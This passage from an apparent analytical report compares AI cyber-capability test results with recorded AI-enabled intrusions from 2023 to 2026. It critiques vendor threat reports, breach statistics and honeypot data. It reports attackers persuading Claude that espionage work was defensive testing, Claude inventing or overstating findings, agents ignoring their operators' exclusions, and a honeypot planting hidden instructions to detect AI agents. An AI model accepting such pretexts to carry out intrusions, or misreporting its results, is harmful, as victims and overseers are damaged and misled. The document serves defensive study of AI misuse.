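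In 2026, OpenAI's case reports turned from hacking to scams and influence operations. The contents of February's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include both but nothing labelled as a cyber operation. June's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two propaganda campaigns. In August, OpenAI disclosed a Cambodian scam network (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*) and Russian propaganda (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*). Its 8 October report concerned influence operations from Russia and Iran, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

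Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, the dataset by Guru and colleagues in June 2026, and a new set of cases in September 2026.

| Report | Unit counted and period | Targets, successes and harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | Operations: more than 20 since the start of 2024, of all kinds | SweetSpecter's targets, and the failure of its emails to OpenAI |
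| OpenAI, February 2025 | Accounts potentially linked to North Korean groups | One kind of target, cryptocurrency |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Ten cases in three months, two of them about hacking | OpenAI could not assess the success of a job-fraud scheme |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Networks: over 40 since February 2024, of all kinds; three hacking cases | Some targets; OpenAI could not verify what happened off its platform |
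| OpenAI, February 2026 | Cases, mainly scams and influence operations | No case labelled as a cyber operation |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Two clusters of accounts | No hacking; the propaganda had little reach (Breakout Scale 1) |
| OpenAI's October 2026 report | Clusters of accounts, number undisclosed | No hacking; the Russian operation had wide reach (Breakout Scale 5) |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | One espionage campaign, GTG-1002 | Compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries |
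| Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | 832 banned accounts, March 2025 to March 2026 | No count of targets, successes or losses |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Selected operations, December 2025 to August 2026 | Targets, compromises and amounts of stolen data; no total for financial losses |

These figures cannot form a time series because the unit changes from operations to networks, cases and accounts, and one network may contain many accounts. The total in OpenAI's reports rose from "more than 20" to "over 40", but it is a running total, so it cannot fall, and it also includes scams and propaganda.

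The lack of hacking cases in OpenAI's 2026 reports does not show that hackers had stopped using ChatGPT. The June report, for example, covers only Chinese influence operations aimed at debates about AI and technology policy, so it would leave out other misuse however common it was.

### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues published the broadest study of how hackers use one developer's models. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over twelve months. They chose these from a larger set of accounts banned for the same reason because there was enough detail to assign ATT&CK labels to what the users had done.

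Anthropic summarized each account's activity. The researchers extracted the tactics and techniques from these summaries and matched them to the version of ATT&CK in use at the time. This gave 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques. The 482 include sub-techniques (ATT&CK's finer divisions) and a few entries from its separate section on mobile devices.

An observation seems to mean that a technique appeared in an account's summary, however often the person used it, because the average is about 17 observations per account and the median account used 16 different techniques. Someone who attacked one company could therefore look identical in these data to someone who attacked a hundred in the same way.

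The accounts used AI much more for preparing attacks than for working inside a victim's network:

- 560 accounts, or 67.3%, used it to develop malware.
- 64.7% used it to disguise files or code.
- 55.9% used it for collecting data from a computer.
- 54.9% used it for weakening a target's defences.
- 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement.

Lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact together made up 8.7% of all observations, and lateral movement alone made up only 0.7%. Guru and colleagues conclude that most attackers used models in the early stages of an attack and much less once inside a live network.

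That describes these accounts fairly, but the reason is uncertain. Attackers may have preferred their existing tools for the later stages, models may have refused to help with those stages, or some attackers may never have got into a network. A low figure for lateral movement is therefore only weak evidence that models were bad at it.

From the first six months to the second, account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%. Developing capabilities, the category that includes malware development, fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. Account discovery and exfiltration usually require an attacker to have already broken in, so the shift suggests that more of the recorded activity concerned live intrusions.

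Every observation fitted somewhere in the ATT&CK catalogue, but at the time it had no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. Counting techniques would therefore not have shown what was unusual about the attackers behind GTG-1002. Their AI agent carried out much of the campaign on its own, but they used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts used.

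### What the risk score measures

Guru and colleagues also gave every account an AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, from 0 to 100. The score adds up three signals: how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the impact that investigators observed or thought possible. The total is classed as low, medium, high or critical.

Adding the signals deliberately departs from the usual formula for cyber risk, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact. SaferAI also multiplies factors to estimate yearly damage, so the estimate is zero if any factor is zero. That makes sense for a prediction, because an attack that never succeeds does no direct damage.

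An investigator deciding which accounts need attention could miss some if the scores are multiplied. In an invented example, an attacker scores 30 points for threat and 30 for the model's contribution, but 0 for impact because no victim is known. Adding the scores gives 60, but multiplying them gives 0, even though the attacker may have working malware that they haven't used yet. Guru and colleagues also mention an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a dangerous program. The user means no harm, but the developer still needs to know that its model helped build it.

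The researchers acknowledge that, as a result, the scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". A score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of a break-in, or twice the damage of a score of 40. The impact signal can also be based on potential harm, so a high score does not show that anyone suffered a loss.

The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and the researchers call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. But they also say that their scoring gives such activities the highest risk weight, so the scoring itself produces part of this difference. To find out whether attackers who use AI this way do the most harm, researchers would need a separate record of what happened to the victims.

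The team avoided one such circularity by removing technical skill from the score before testing whether skilled attackers scored higher on the rest. The correlation was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the remaining score. The number of techniques an attacker used was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. It also made little difference whether attackers used the chat interface, the API or Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with an AI agent, which 80% of them had misused.

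The most emphasized finding is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second, although Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. By itself, this 1.7-fold rise means only that a larger share of the selected accounts looked worrying by Anthropic's criteria. It does not measure the rate of successful intrusions or the growth in harm.

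### The September 2026 cases

Anthropic's September report comes closer to outcome data because its hacking section identifies victims by type and often states what the attackers took. The report covers seven kinds of misuse, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic labels each attacker with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", and a number.

The company defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and considers it in terms of speed, scale and depth. It does not define depth precisely, but the term seems to refer to how far attackers get into a victim's systems and how many stages of the attack AI supports. The five main cases include facts relevant to all three.

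| Case | Targets | Compromises reported by Anthropic | Role of AI | Claimed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, apparently Russian state espionage | More than 20 organizations, mostly government, diplomatic and defence bodies in Ukraine and Europe | Mail from at least eight organizations and two makers of drone parts; three hotel Wi-Fi suppliers; over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority | Built tools, ran phishing and carried out parts of intrusions under human direction | Speed: rebuilt malware automatically after detection. Scale: extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes. Depth: helped at every stage |
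| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Companies in software, technology, aviation and energy, among others | Over a terabyte from a technology provider; airline systems; software suppliers and their customers' data | Searched for credentials, explored systems and extracted data; did nearly all the work in one breach | Speed: from one stolen token to full control of a cloud system in about three hours. Scale: login tokens from over 40 companies in 34 hours. Depth: reached customers through suppliers |
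| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators | About 50 organizations in many sectors, including governments | An education-technology company, a retailer and a Southeast Asian government agency | Looked for unknown flaws, wrote and tested exploits, and directed sub-agents | Speed: over a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. Scale: parallel work that continued unattended. Depth: working exploits for several kinds of security and network device |
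| GTG-50029, one French-speaking hacktivist | 42 entities, including European political parties, media and think tanks | Internal access to at least 14; an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases | Developed an exploit, managed sub-agents and helped build a search engine for stolen personal data | Speed: wrote and debugged an exploit in one session. Scale: one person handled dozens of targets. Depth: internal access and lasting footholds |
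| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | About 26 gigabytes from one victim; API keys from an AI supplier | Ran reconnaissance and exploitation with parallel agents | Speed and scale: attacked about 30 companies in four days. Depth: used stolen keys to continue the attacks |

The figure of more than 20 organizations for GTG-20006 counts targets as well as victims, since it includes organizations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a campaign that "hit" more than 20 government and defence organizations, so a reader who relied on it would overstate the confirmed successes.

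Only the hacktivist case has something like a success rate. The hacktivist gained access to 14 of 42 entities, or one in three, but SaferAI's formula requires the chance of success per attempt. The hacktivist may have tried many times against each entity, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts. The case was also included in the report because it was remarkable, so one in three would be a poor estimate for hacktivists in general.

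Even the number of victims depends on how they are counted. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, which could count as one intrusion or about 200 affected organizations. In another supplier breach, the attacker took data from thousands of customers. Two analysts with the same information could publish totals that differ by a factor of hundreds, so anyone predicting intrusions has to specify which of the two they are counting.

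Anthropic separates some of what it knows from what the attackers claimed. The ShinyHunters affiliates said they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers at customers' homes, and Anthropic reports this only as a claim. This caution is sensible because attackers exaggerate. CNA reported that operators in the Russian influence operation OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved.

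But Anthropic does not explain how it confirmed each compromise. In its section on influence operations, Anthropic says that it cannot observe an operation once it is live, and that it then relies on public research and data from other companies, but the hacking section has no similar explanation. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. That failure is well supported, since Anthropic was in a good position to know whether anyone had reached its own model.

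The outcome of GTG-10007's research is also uncertain. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. It also tried to exploit governments' security and network devices, but Anthropic does not say how many of those attempts worked. Its automated reconnaissance reached many countries, but its hands-on work targeted only victims in China. The evidence that the group found flaws is much stronger than the evidence that it broke into a foreign ministry.

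The claims about uplift are based mostly on the investigators' judgement. Anthropic defines uplift by comparison with the harm the same attacker would have caused without AI, but none of the cases includes that comparison. Anthropic says campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier. The speed of some breaches and the number of victims per attacker make this plausible, especially for a hacktivist who worked alone.

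The attackers mostly used familiar methods, such as phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws in unpatched systems. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, which agrees with OpenAI's finding a year earlier. But OpenAI described people who used AI to make existing work more efficient, while Anthropic argues that cheap labour from AI has closed much of the gap between lone attackers and state groups. Both could be right, because the cases come from different periods and involve different models, and Anthropic deliberately chose striking examples. The two sets of cases are too selective to show how quickly the typical attacker changed between the two periods.

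More autonomous operations did not always do more harm. Some ran for hours or days with little supervision, but people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. A test of how long a model can work alone therefore leaves out much of what determines the damage.

More basically, these cases are difficult to match with test scores because Anthropic says the hackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but does not say which version each group used. The company released several versions during the nine months the cases cover. It found no malicious hacking with its more capable Mythos and Fable models, which had stronger safeguards, so the cases provide no direct check on Mythos Preview's high scores.

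## What security firms and incident responders see from the victim's side

A security firm that investigates a break-in can examine the victim's machines and often establish what the attacker reached and took. Unlike an AI developer, it usually can't see the attacker's exchanges with a model, which happened elsewhere. Investigators therefore have to infer AI use from what the attacker left behind, and some of these signs are much stronger evidence than others.

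### Signs in malware and code

The clearest sign of AI use is malware that contacts a model while it runs. In July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, found a phishing campaign that delivered such a program, called LAMEHUG, to government bodies. According to its entry in MITRE ATT&CK, LAMEHUG used a Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face to write commands for collecting documents and system information. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a guide to detecting the program, notes that traffic of this kind is abnormal in most company networks.

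LAMEHUG almost certainly used AI, but it is less clear who the attackers were. CERT-UA linked the campaign to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, with only "a moderate level of confidence", as quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*. The ATT&CK entry lists APT28 as a user of the program without mentioning that uncertainty. The case is also weak evidence of uplift, because a programmer could have written such short commands in advance.

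Malware that a model helped write, but that never contacts one, is harder to recognize, so investigators look at the style of the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool. Its code contained many tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity rating, and was laid out like a textbook example. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini.

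These traces are better evidence about who wrote the code than about who found the flaw, since a person could find a flaw and ask a model to write the code. Google also noted that the flaw was a logic error, a type that leading models are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss. Crediting a model with the discovery for that reason would not provide an independent check on the test scores, because it assumes that models have the skill being tested. The case also does not add to the count of successful attacks. The criminals planned to use the exploit on many targets, but Google found it first and may have prevented its use.

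Investigators who see only the finished code can also misjudge how many people made it. VoidLink, a malware framework for Linux systems that Check Point's researchers described in January 2026, looked like the work of a well-resourced team. The developer's exposed planning files and other working material showed that one person had probably built most of it with an AI coding agent in less than a week. This material is strong evidence of faster development, but it doesn't show what the tool did to victims.

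Coding agents often leave logs of their users' instructions on the computers where they run. Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, collected many such logs from tools including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. In one, a novice who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions wanted to use them to overload other people's systems. Another contained a political email campaign to promote a mobile game, but Talos could not confirm that anyone had sent the emails.

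Talos concluded that attackers' skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. Novices got working but limited tools and struggled to improve them, while experts built very effective ones. But the logs come only from people who failed to protect or delete them, and some of those people were doing vulnerability research for rewards. The logs therefore can't show how common either kind of attacker is.

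### Speed

Speed is a weaker sign than any of these, because ordinary scripts have attacked many machines at once for decades. GreyNoise, a company that watches attack traffic through a worldwide network of sensors, documented a campaign in which AI agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise could tie the campaign to AI because it saw the attacker's infrastructure, where hundreds of agents were running on OpenAI's Codex software with a DeepSeek model.

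The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, targeted PaperCut, a program that organizations use to manage printing. PaperCut published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. Four days later, the attacker started with an empty workspace and compromised a first real victim in just under four hours. The campaign compromised at least 440 servers, which GreyNoise traced to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries.

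Few public accounts give so much detail about how far an attacker got:

| Result | Number of victims | Share of the 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Theft of login credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Theft of deeper system or network secrets | 147 | 33% |
| Administrator control of the whole network | 12 | 3% |

The attacker had not followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise stopped observing, so the last row does not mean that the agents failed 97% of the time. Where the agents did take over a network, they needed between 5 and 144 minutes. The figures also don't give a success rate for the first break-in, because GreyNoise gives no total for the number of addresses attacked. The attacker's list held 1,005 possible addresses at one point, but its contents kept changing.

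The agents also failed to follow some of their instructions. The attacker had excluded 28 countries, but GreyNoise's table lists 20 victims in eight of them, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise could not yet tell whether the attacker would steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access to someone else.

### Captured servers

The best evidence comes from servers that attackers used but left unsecured. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered a large amount of material from a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the victims included the federal tax authority, the electoral institute and several state governments. Claude executed thousands of commands on their networks.

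According to Check Point, investigators learned how the operator had worked only after they recovered this material from the attacker's servers. Judged only by evidence from the victims' networks, the campaign might have looked like an ordinary series of breaches. If so, analysts may have counted many other AI-enabled intrusions as conventional ones.

Two other companies examined parts of the Mexican case. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, according to a news report that Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Dragos, a firm that specializes in industrial systems, analysed more than 350 files from the break-in at Monterrey's water utility, most of them AI-written scripts, for *AI in the Breach*. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the data the attacker had collected.

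At the utility, Claude identified a server that connected the office network with the systems that run the water supply. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems. An automated attempt to guess the password failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems. Dragos says the attack used familiar methods, but that AI cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours. Like Anthropic's claims about uplift, this claim is not based on a comparison with a similar attack without AI.

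Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, found a case that comes closer to such a comparison. A Chinese-speaking attacker ran a DeepSeek agent that chose vulnerabilities, looked for targets and tried to break in, apparently without human input after the first instruction. It found a few systems with vulnerable software, but their settings blocked every attempt. The attacker also targeted other systems by hand, stealing data from three organizations and running commands on 11 servers.

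The manual attacks clearly did better, but they used different flaws against different targets, so the contrast does not measure the effect of AI. Unit 42 also found signs of a further batch of attacks, for which the attacker had deleted the list of targets. Unit 42 described the agent's work as a functional autonomous attack capability and called the margin of failure narrow. The records support "functional" if it means the agent could carry out the steps in order. The claim of a narrow margin is harder to accept, because an attack that needs an unusual setting fails wherever that setting is absent, and the agent had already checked dozens of systems.

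Unit 42 saw all this because the agent, when asked to share files, mistakenly exposed the attacker's entire home directory to the internet, including the instructions, target lists and session logs. Captured servers can provide very reliable evidence about a single attacker, but they only reveal attackers who made mistakes or let their agents make them.

| Sign | Documented case | Confidence that AI was used | What remains uncertain |
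|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that contacts a model | LAMEHUG | Very high | Whether AI improved the attack |
| Style of the code | Login-bypass exploit found by Google | Google says high; depends on expert judgement | Whether a model found the flaw |
| Files left by a coding agent | VoidLink | High | Whether anyone used the product, and with what result |
| Inhuman speed | PaperCut campaign | Low from speed alone; high with the attacker's infrastructure | The number of attempts and the final harm |
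| Captured server | Mexican government breaches | Very high | How typical the attacker is |

### Google's reports from 2025 to November 2026

Google's Threat Intelligence Group sees how people misuse Gemini and also draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. In January 2025, the group reported that attackers were using Gemini to work faster but had not gained new capabilities from it. That November, it described malware that called AI models during an attack, including LAMEHUG, which it tracks under another name.

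The February 2026 edition from Google Threat Intelligence Group still mainly described productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. The May edition reported the login-bypass exploit. It also described a suspected Chinese group that had used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. That account covered how the agents searched for weaknesses, and Google did not report a successful break-in.

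On 8 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group published another edition, which included a case from Mandiant's investigations. An attacker who had broken into an organization's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign to steal login credentials from others. The campaign took less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. AI agents looked for vulnerable systems and fixed technical problems without further instructions.

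Google did not count this as full autonomy because it had not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". Ten weeks later, on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that AI-driven attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". It reported that attackers had, for the first time, fully automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, "without a human in the loop".

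The main evidence was a system called exploit_agent, which Google found on an exposed server. The system used several models to compare software before and after a security update, work out which flaw the update had fixed, write an exploit and launch it. The server also held stolen data and scripts for later stages of an attack. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

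Google's definition of full automation is narrower than the phrase may suggest. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that the "first" was a case in which models automated finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to gain unauthorized access. AI doesn't have to choose the overall goal, move through the victim's network or make money from the result. "Finding" a vulnerability also includes working out a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed, which is easier than discovering one nobody knew about.

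The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* says that Google's September finding was that it had seen no fully autonomous *zero-day* exploitation. If that was what Google meant, exploit_agent does not contradict the finding, because the system worked on flaws that already had a fix. Help Net Security quotes broader wording, and if Google meant that, it reported in November what it had not seen in September.

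Even then, attackers may not have changed much in ten weeks. The PaperCut campaign had begun on 31 August. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that another attacker was already using a modified open-source agent system called PentAGI against many Asian organizations in August. According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, that activity consisted of researching the targets and scanning for vulnerabilities. Neither case necessarily meets Google's November definition, but both show that reports can appear well after the events.

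Google gives no success rate for exploit_agent, and it does not name the victims or say how many there were. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google does not explicitly link the stolen data to any exploit the system produced. The evidence is therefore strong that someone built and ran such a system and that the operator had stolen data. There is weaker evidence that the AI-written exploits worked on real victims, which is the most important point for a comparison with test scores.

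Vanderlee expects the wider reach of automated campaigns to make up for any fall in their success rate. In SaferAI's formula, this would mean more attempts per attacker and a lower chance of success for each attempt, which could still produce more intrusions. Some evidence suggests the success rate is lower. Many AI-generated exploits do not work, and hundreds of broken ones appeared after updates to the programming language PHP in October 2026. But without counts of attempts and successes, nobody can check whether wider reach makes up for the lower success rate.

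Google's broader statistics cannot fill this gap. Google recorded an average of eight zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026, with 22 in August. The rise is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but the totals are not limited to exploits made with AI, and better detection or more searching could also raise them. Google also promotes its own security products alongside these findings, which is a reason to look closely at its definitions but not to dismiss the cases.

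### What breach statistics add

Statistics from many breaches could in principle show how common AI-enabled intrusions are. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report on its investigations, attributed most successful intrusions to familiar human and technical failures, and did not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI. This judgement is useful because Mandiant investigates breaches whether or not anyone suspects AI. But its investigators could miss an attacker's use of a model, as those in Mexico might have without the captured material.

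Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, another annual survey, includes part of Anthropic's data on banned accounts. Similar patterns in the two companies' reports would therefore not be independent confirmation, because both would rest on the same accounts.

The security company CrowdStrike reported in its *2026 Global Threat Report* that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" had risen by 89% in a year. As worded, the figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not AI played a part in the attack. Suppose ten groups carry the label in the first year, and each makes ten attacks a year. If analysts then discover that nine other groups use AI, and those groups also make ten attacks a year, the count rises by 90%, from 100 to 190, even though no group is attacking more often.

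The real increase in CrowdStrike's data may have causes other than AI, including more attacks by the same groups. To separate these causes, a reader would need to know which groups had CrowdStrike's label each year, when CrowdStrike applied it and how many of their attacks showed direct signs of AI. The 89% figure alone doesn't show whether AI had a large effect on attacks or none.

A claim about ransomware shows how badly this kind of labelling can go wrong. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), a working paper by researchers at MIT's business school and the company Safe Security, examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed roughly 80% of them to attackers who used AI. On its website, MIT restated this as 80% of ransomware attacks using AI.

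The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper described, without evidence, almost every major ransomware group as using AI. It even included Emotet, a malware operation best known for activity long before current AI tools. MIT removed the paper in late 2025 after the criticism.

The large sample could not correct this error, because a few ransomware groups account for a large share of attacks and one wrong decision about a group can misclassify hundreds of incidents. Even a group correctly labeled as using AI could have used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note and carried out all its break-ins without AI. A sound count would need evidence for each incident and a category for cases where investigators cannot tell whether AI was used.

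AI can also be involved in a breach without helping the attacker. TechRadar reports that Mandiant handled several cases in 2026 in which criminals stole access to victims' AI services and ran up bills of more than $100,000 a day. In the worst cases, losses reached $1 million. These figures for harm are unusually clear, but AI was the target of the theft, so a count of "AI-related incidents" that included such cases would be weak evidence of models' hacking ability.

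### Criminal forums and decoy servers

Criminals' own discussions provide evidence of AI adoption regardless of who gets caught. In *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (2023), Sophos examined four criminal forums and found much scepticism about language models. On two of the forums, it found only about 100 posts on AI, compared with about 1,000 on cryptocurrency over the same period. Sophos sells protection against cybercrime, but this finding did not exaggerate the threat.

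The study is a useful baseline for the first year after ChatGPT's release, but it does not cover the coding agents that followed. Posts are also an uncertain measure of use, because some people advertise tools that do not work and capable groups may have no reason to discuss their methods with strangers. A rise in posts would be stronger evidence of growing interest than of more successful intrusions.

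A honeypot is a decoy server that exists only to attract attackers, and it records what they do rather than what they say. Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, built one to detect AI agents and described it in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024). They hid instructions in the server's replies that a language model might follow but an ordinary script would ignore. They also measured response times, because an agent tends to answer faster than a person.

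In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight potential AI agents. That is roughly one suspected agent per million attempts, but the ratio doesn't measure the share of attackers that were agents, because a single ordinary script can make thousands of attempts. The test could also miss agents that ignored the hidden instructions, and a simple decoy attracts mostly indiscriminate attacks. The result therefore suggests that AI agents were rare in this kind of traffic in late 2024 and early 2025, well before the campaigns of 2026.

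Unlike almost every other source in this field, honeypots also record failed attacks. If researchers ran the same honeypots for several years, they could track the share of attackers that behave like AI agents without relying on victim reports. They would still learn little about harm, because honeypots contain nothing of value.

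## Comparing the scores with the recorded intrusions

The evidence up to November 2026 allows five comparisons between what the tests led people to expect and what investigators later saw. They cover how much early attackers gained from GPT-4, how far a model could get through a full intrusion, which stages of an attack AI helped with, how soon real use followed a test result, and whether the highest-scoring models turned up in attacks. These comparisons are narrower than a correlation like the one between SAT scores and college grades, because the record of AI-enabled intrusions contains too few failed attempts to calculate one.

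### GPT-4 and the hackers of 2023

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI hired outside security experts to test it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes their findings in its system card, a developer's account of a model's tests and risks. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the program was short enough for it to process at once, but it was poor at building exploits for them. It wrote realistic phishing messages when given background on a target. OpenAI concluded that the model did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploitation or moving through a network, and that its tendency to invent facts was a significant limitation.

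A reader of the card could have predicted that hackers would use GPT-4 to write text and small scripts, and that their break-ins would look much the same as before.

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described five state-backed groups that had used OpenAI's models. Two were linked to China, and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) sorts their requests by purpose. All five groups asked for help with scripts or code. Four did research on technologies, organizations or people, and three asked for text or translations that could help them deceive their targets. The North Korean group also asked about publicly known vulnerabilities. Microsoft, which was tracking more than 300 groups, had found no significant attack that used the models it was monitoring.

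OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) says the groups' activities were consistent with the tests, in which the experts found that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of freely available tools without AI.

The prediction and the observation agree, but they are not independent. OpenAI commissioned the tests and ran the service, and it judged the outcome together with Microsoft, its business partner. Its investigators knew the test results when they decided how much the hackers had gained. They could also see requests much better than intrusions, so they might have missed an attack that ChatGPT had helped with. The groups had also only just started using the service. Microsoft described the Russian group as exploring the uses of a new technology, and people seldom reach a tool's limits while they are still exploring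 it.

Reconnaissance fits the prediction less well, because four of the five groups used the models for it even though OpenAI's testers had seen no advantage over existing tools. This may partly be because "reconnaissance" covers different activities. The testers found that GPT-4 struggled to list targets accurately, while the hackers mostly asked background questions. Microsoft likened one Chinese group's questions to the use of a search engine, which hackers can find convenient even if it doesn't improve their attacks.

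GPT-4 did much better in other tests from the same months. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave the model a browser, six public documents about web attacks and a detailed prompt, and tested it on 15 websites built for the purpose, each with a vulnerability. It broke into 11 of them within five attempts. GPT-3.5 broke into one, and the eight open models into none. Without the documents and the detailed prompt, GPT-4's success rate fell to 13%, which may explain why OpenAI's experts had found it so much weaker a year earlier. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (April 2024) reported that a GPT-4 agent had exploited 87% of a set of known flaws in real software, failing on two.

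These results would have led readers to expect more from the five groups than Microsoft saw. But the published accounts don't suggest that any of these groups had built such an agent and failed with it. The field evidence from February 2024 therefore supports the experts' description of GPT-4 as a chatbot, but doesn't establish what the model could do with better scaffolding.

Fang and colleagues also tried their agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal data. The drop from 73% on the test sites to 2% on the real ones depends on both the agent's ability and how many sites had flaws to find. Every test site had one, but nobody knows how many of the real sites did. If only five did, the agent succeeded on 20% of the vulnerable sites.

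### The GTG-1002 campaign

By September 2025, attackers had built the scaffolding. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and the victims included major technology companies and government agencies.

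The attackers' framework divided each intrusion into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude Code. The attackers had persuaded Claude that the work was defensive testing. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the organization's systems, looked for weaknesses, prepared an exploit and wrote a report. A person then decided whether to go ahead. People also approved the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems and the final selection of data to steal. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source ones for security testing.

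Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. It bases this on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests but does not show the calculation, and the percentage would depend heavily on how work is measured. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the human's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. The human share of the decisions would be much larger, because people chose the targets and approved the steps with the most serious consequences.

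Claude also slowed the group down by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. OpenAI's testers had identified the same weakness in GPT-4 two and a half years earlier, so this part of the 2023 prediction was more accurate than the part about exploits.

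The success rate is very uncertain. If "a handful" means 4 of 30 targets, the rate is 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 30%. If it means three, the rate is 10%. If it means six, the rate is 20% and the interval extends to 37%. SaferAI's baseline for ransomware crews without AI, 6.4% per attempt, falls within the first interval, so a count of four is too small to rule out a rate that low. Comparing the rate with this baseline cannot show whether AI helped, because the baseline covers other attackers and counts attempts rather than targets.

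Even the interval assumes that the 30 organizations were similar and independent, and that the group had finished with all of them. But a single group chose the organizations for its own reasons, and Anthropic stopped the campaign partway through by banning accounts over about ten days, so some of the 26 apparent failures may have been intrusions still under way.

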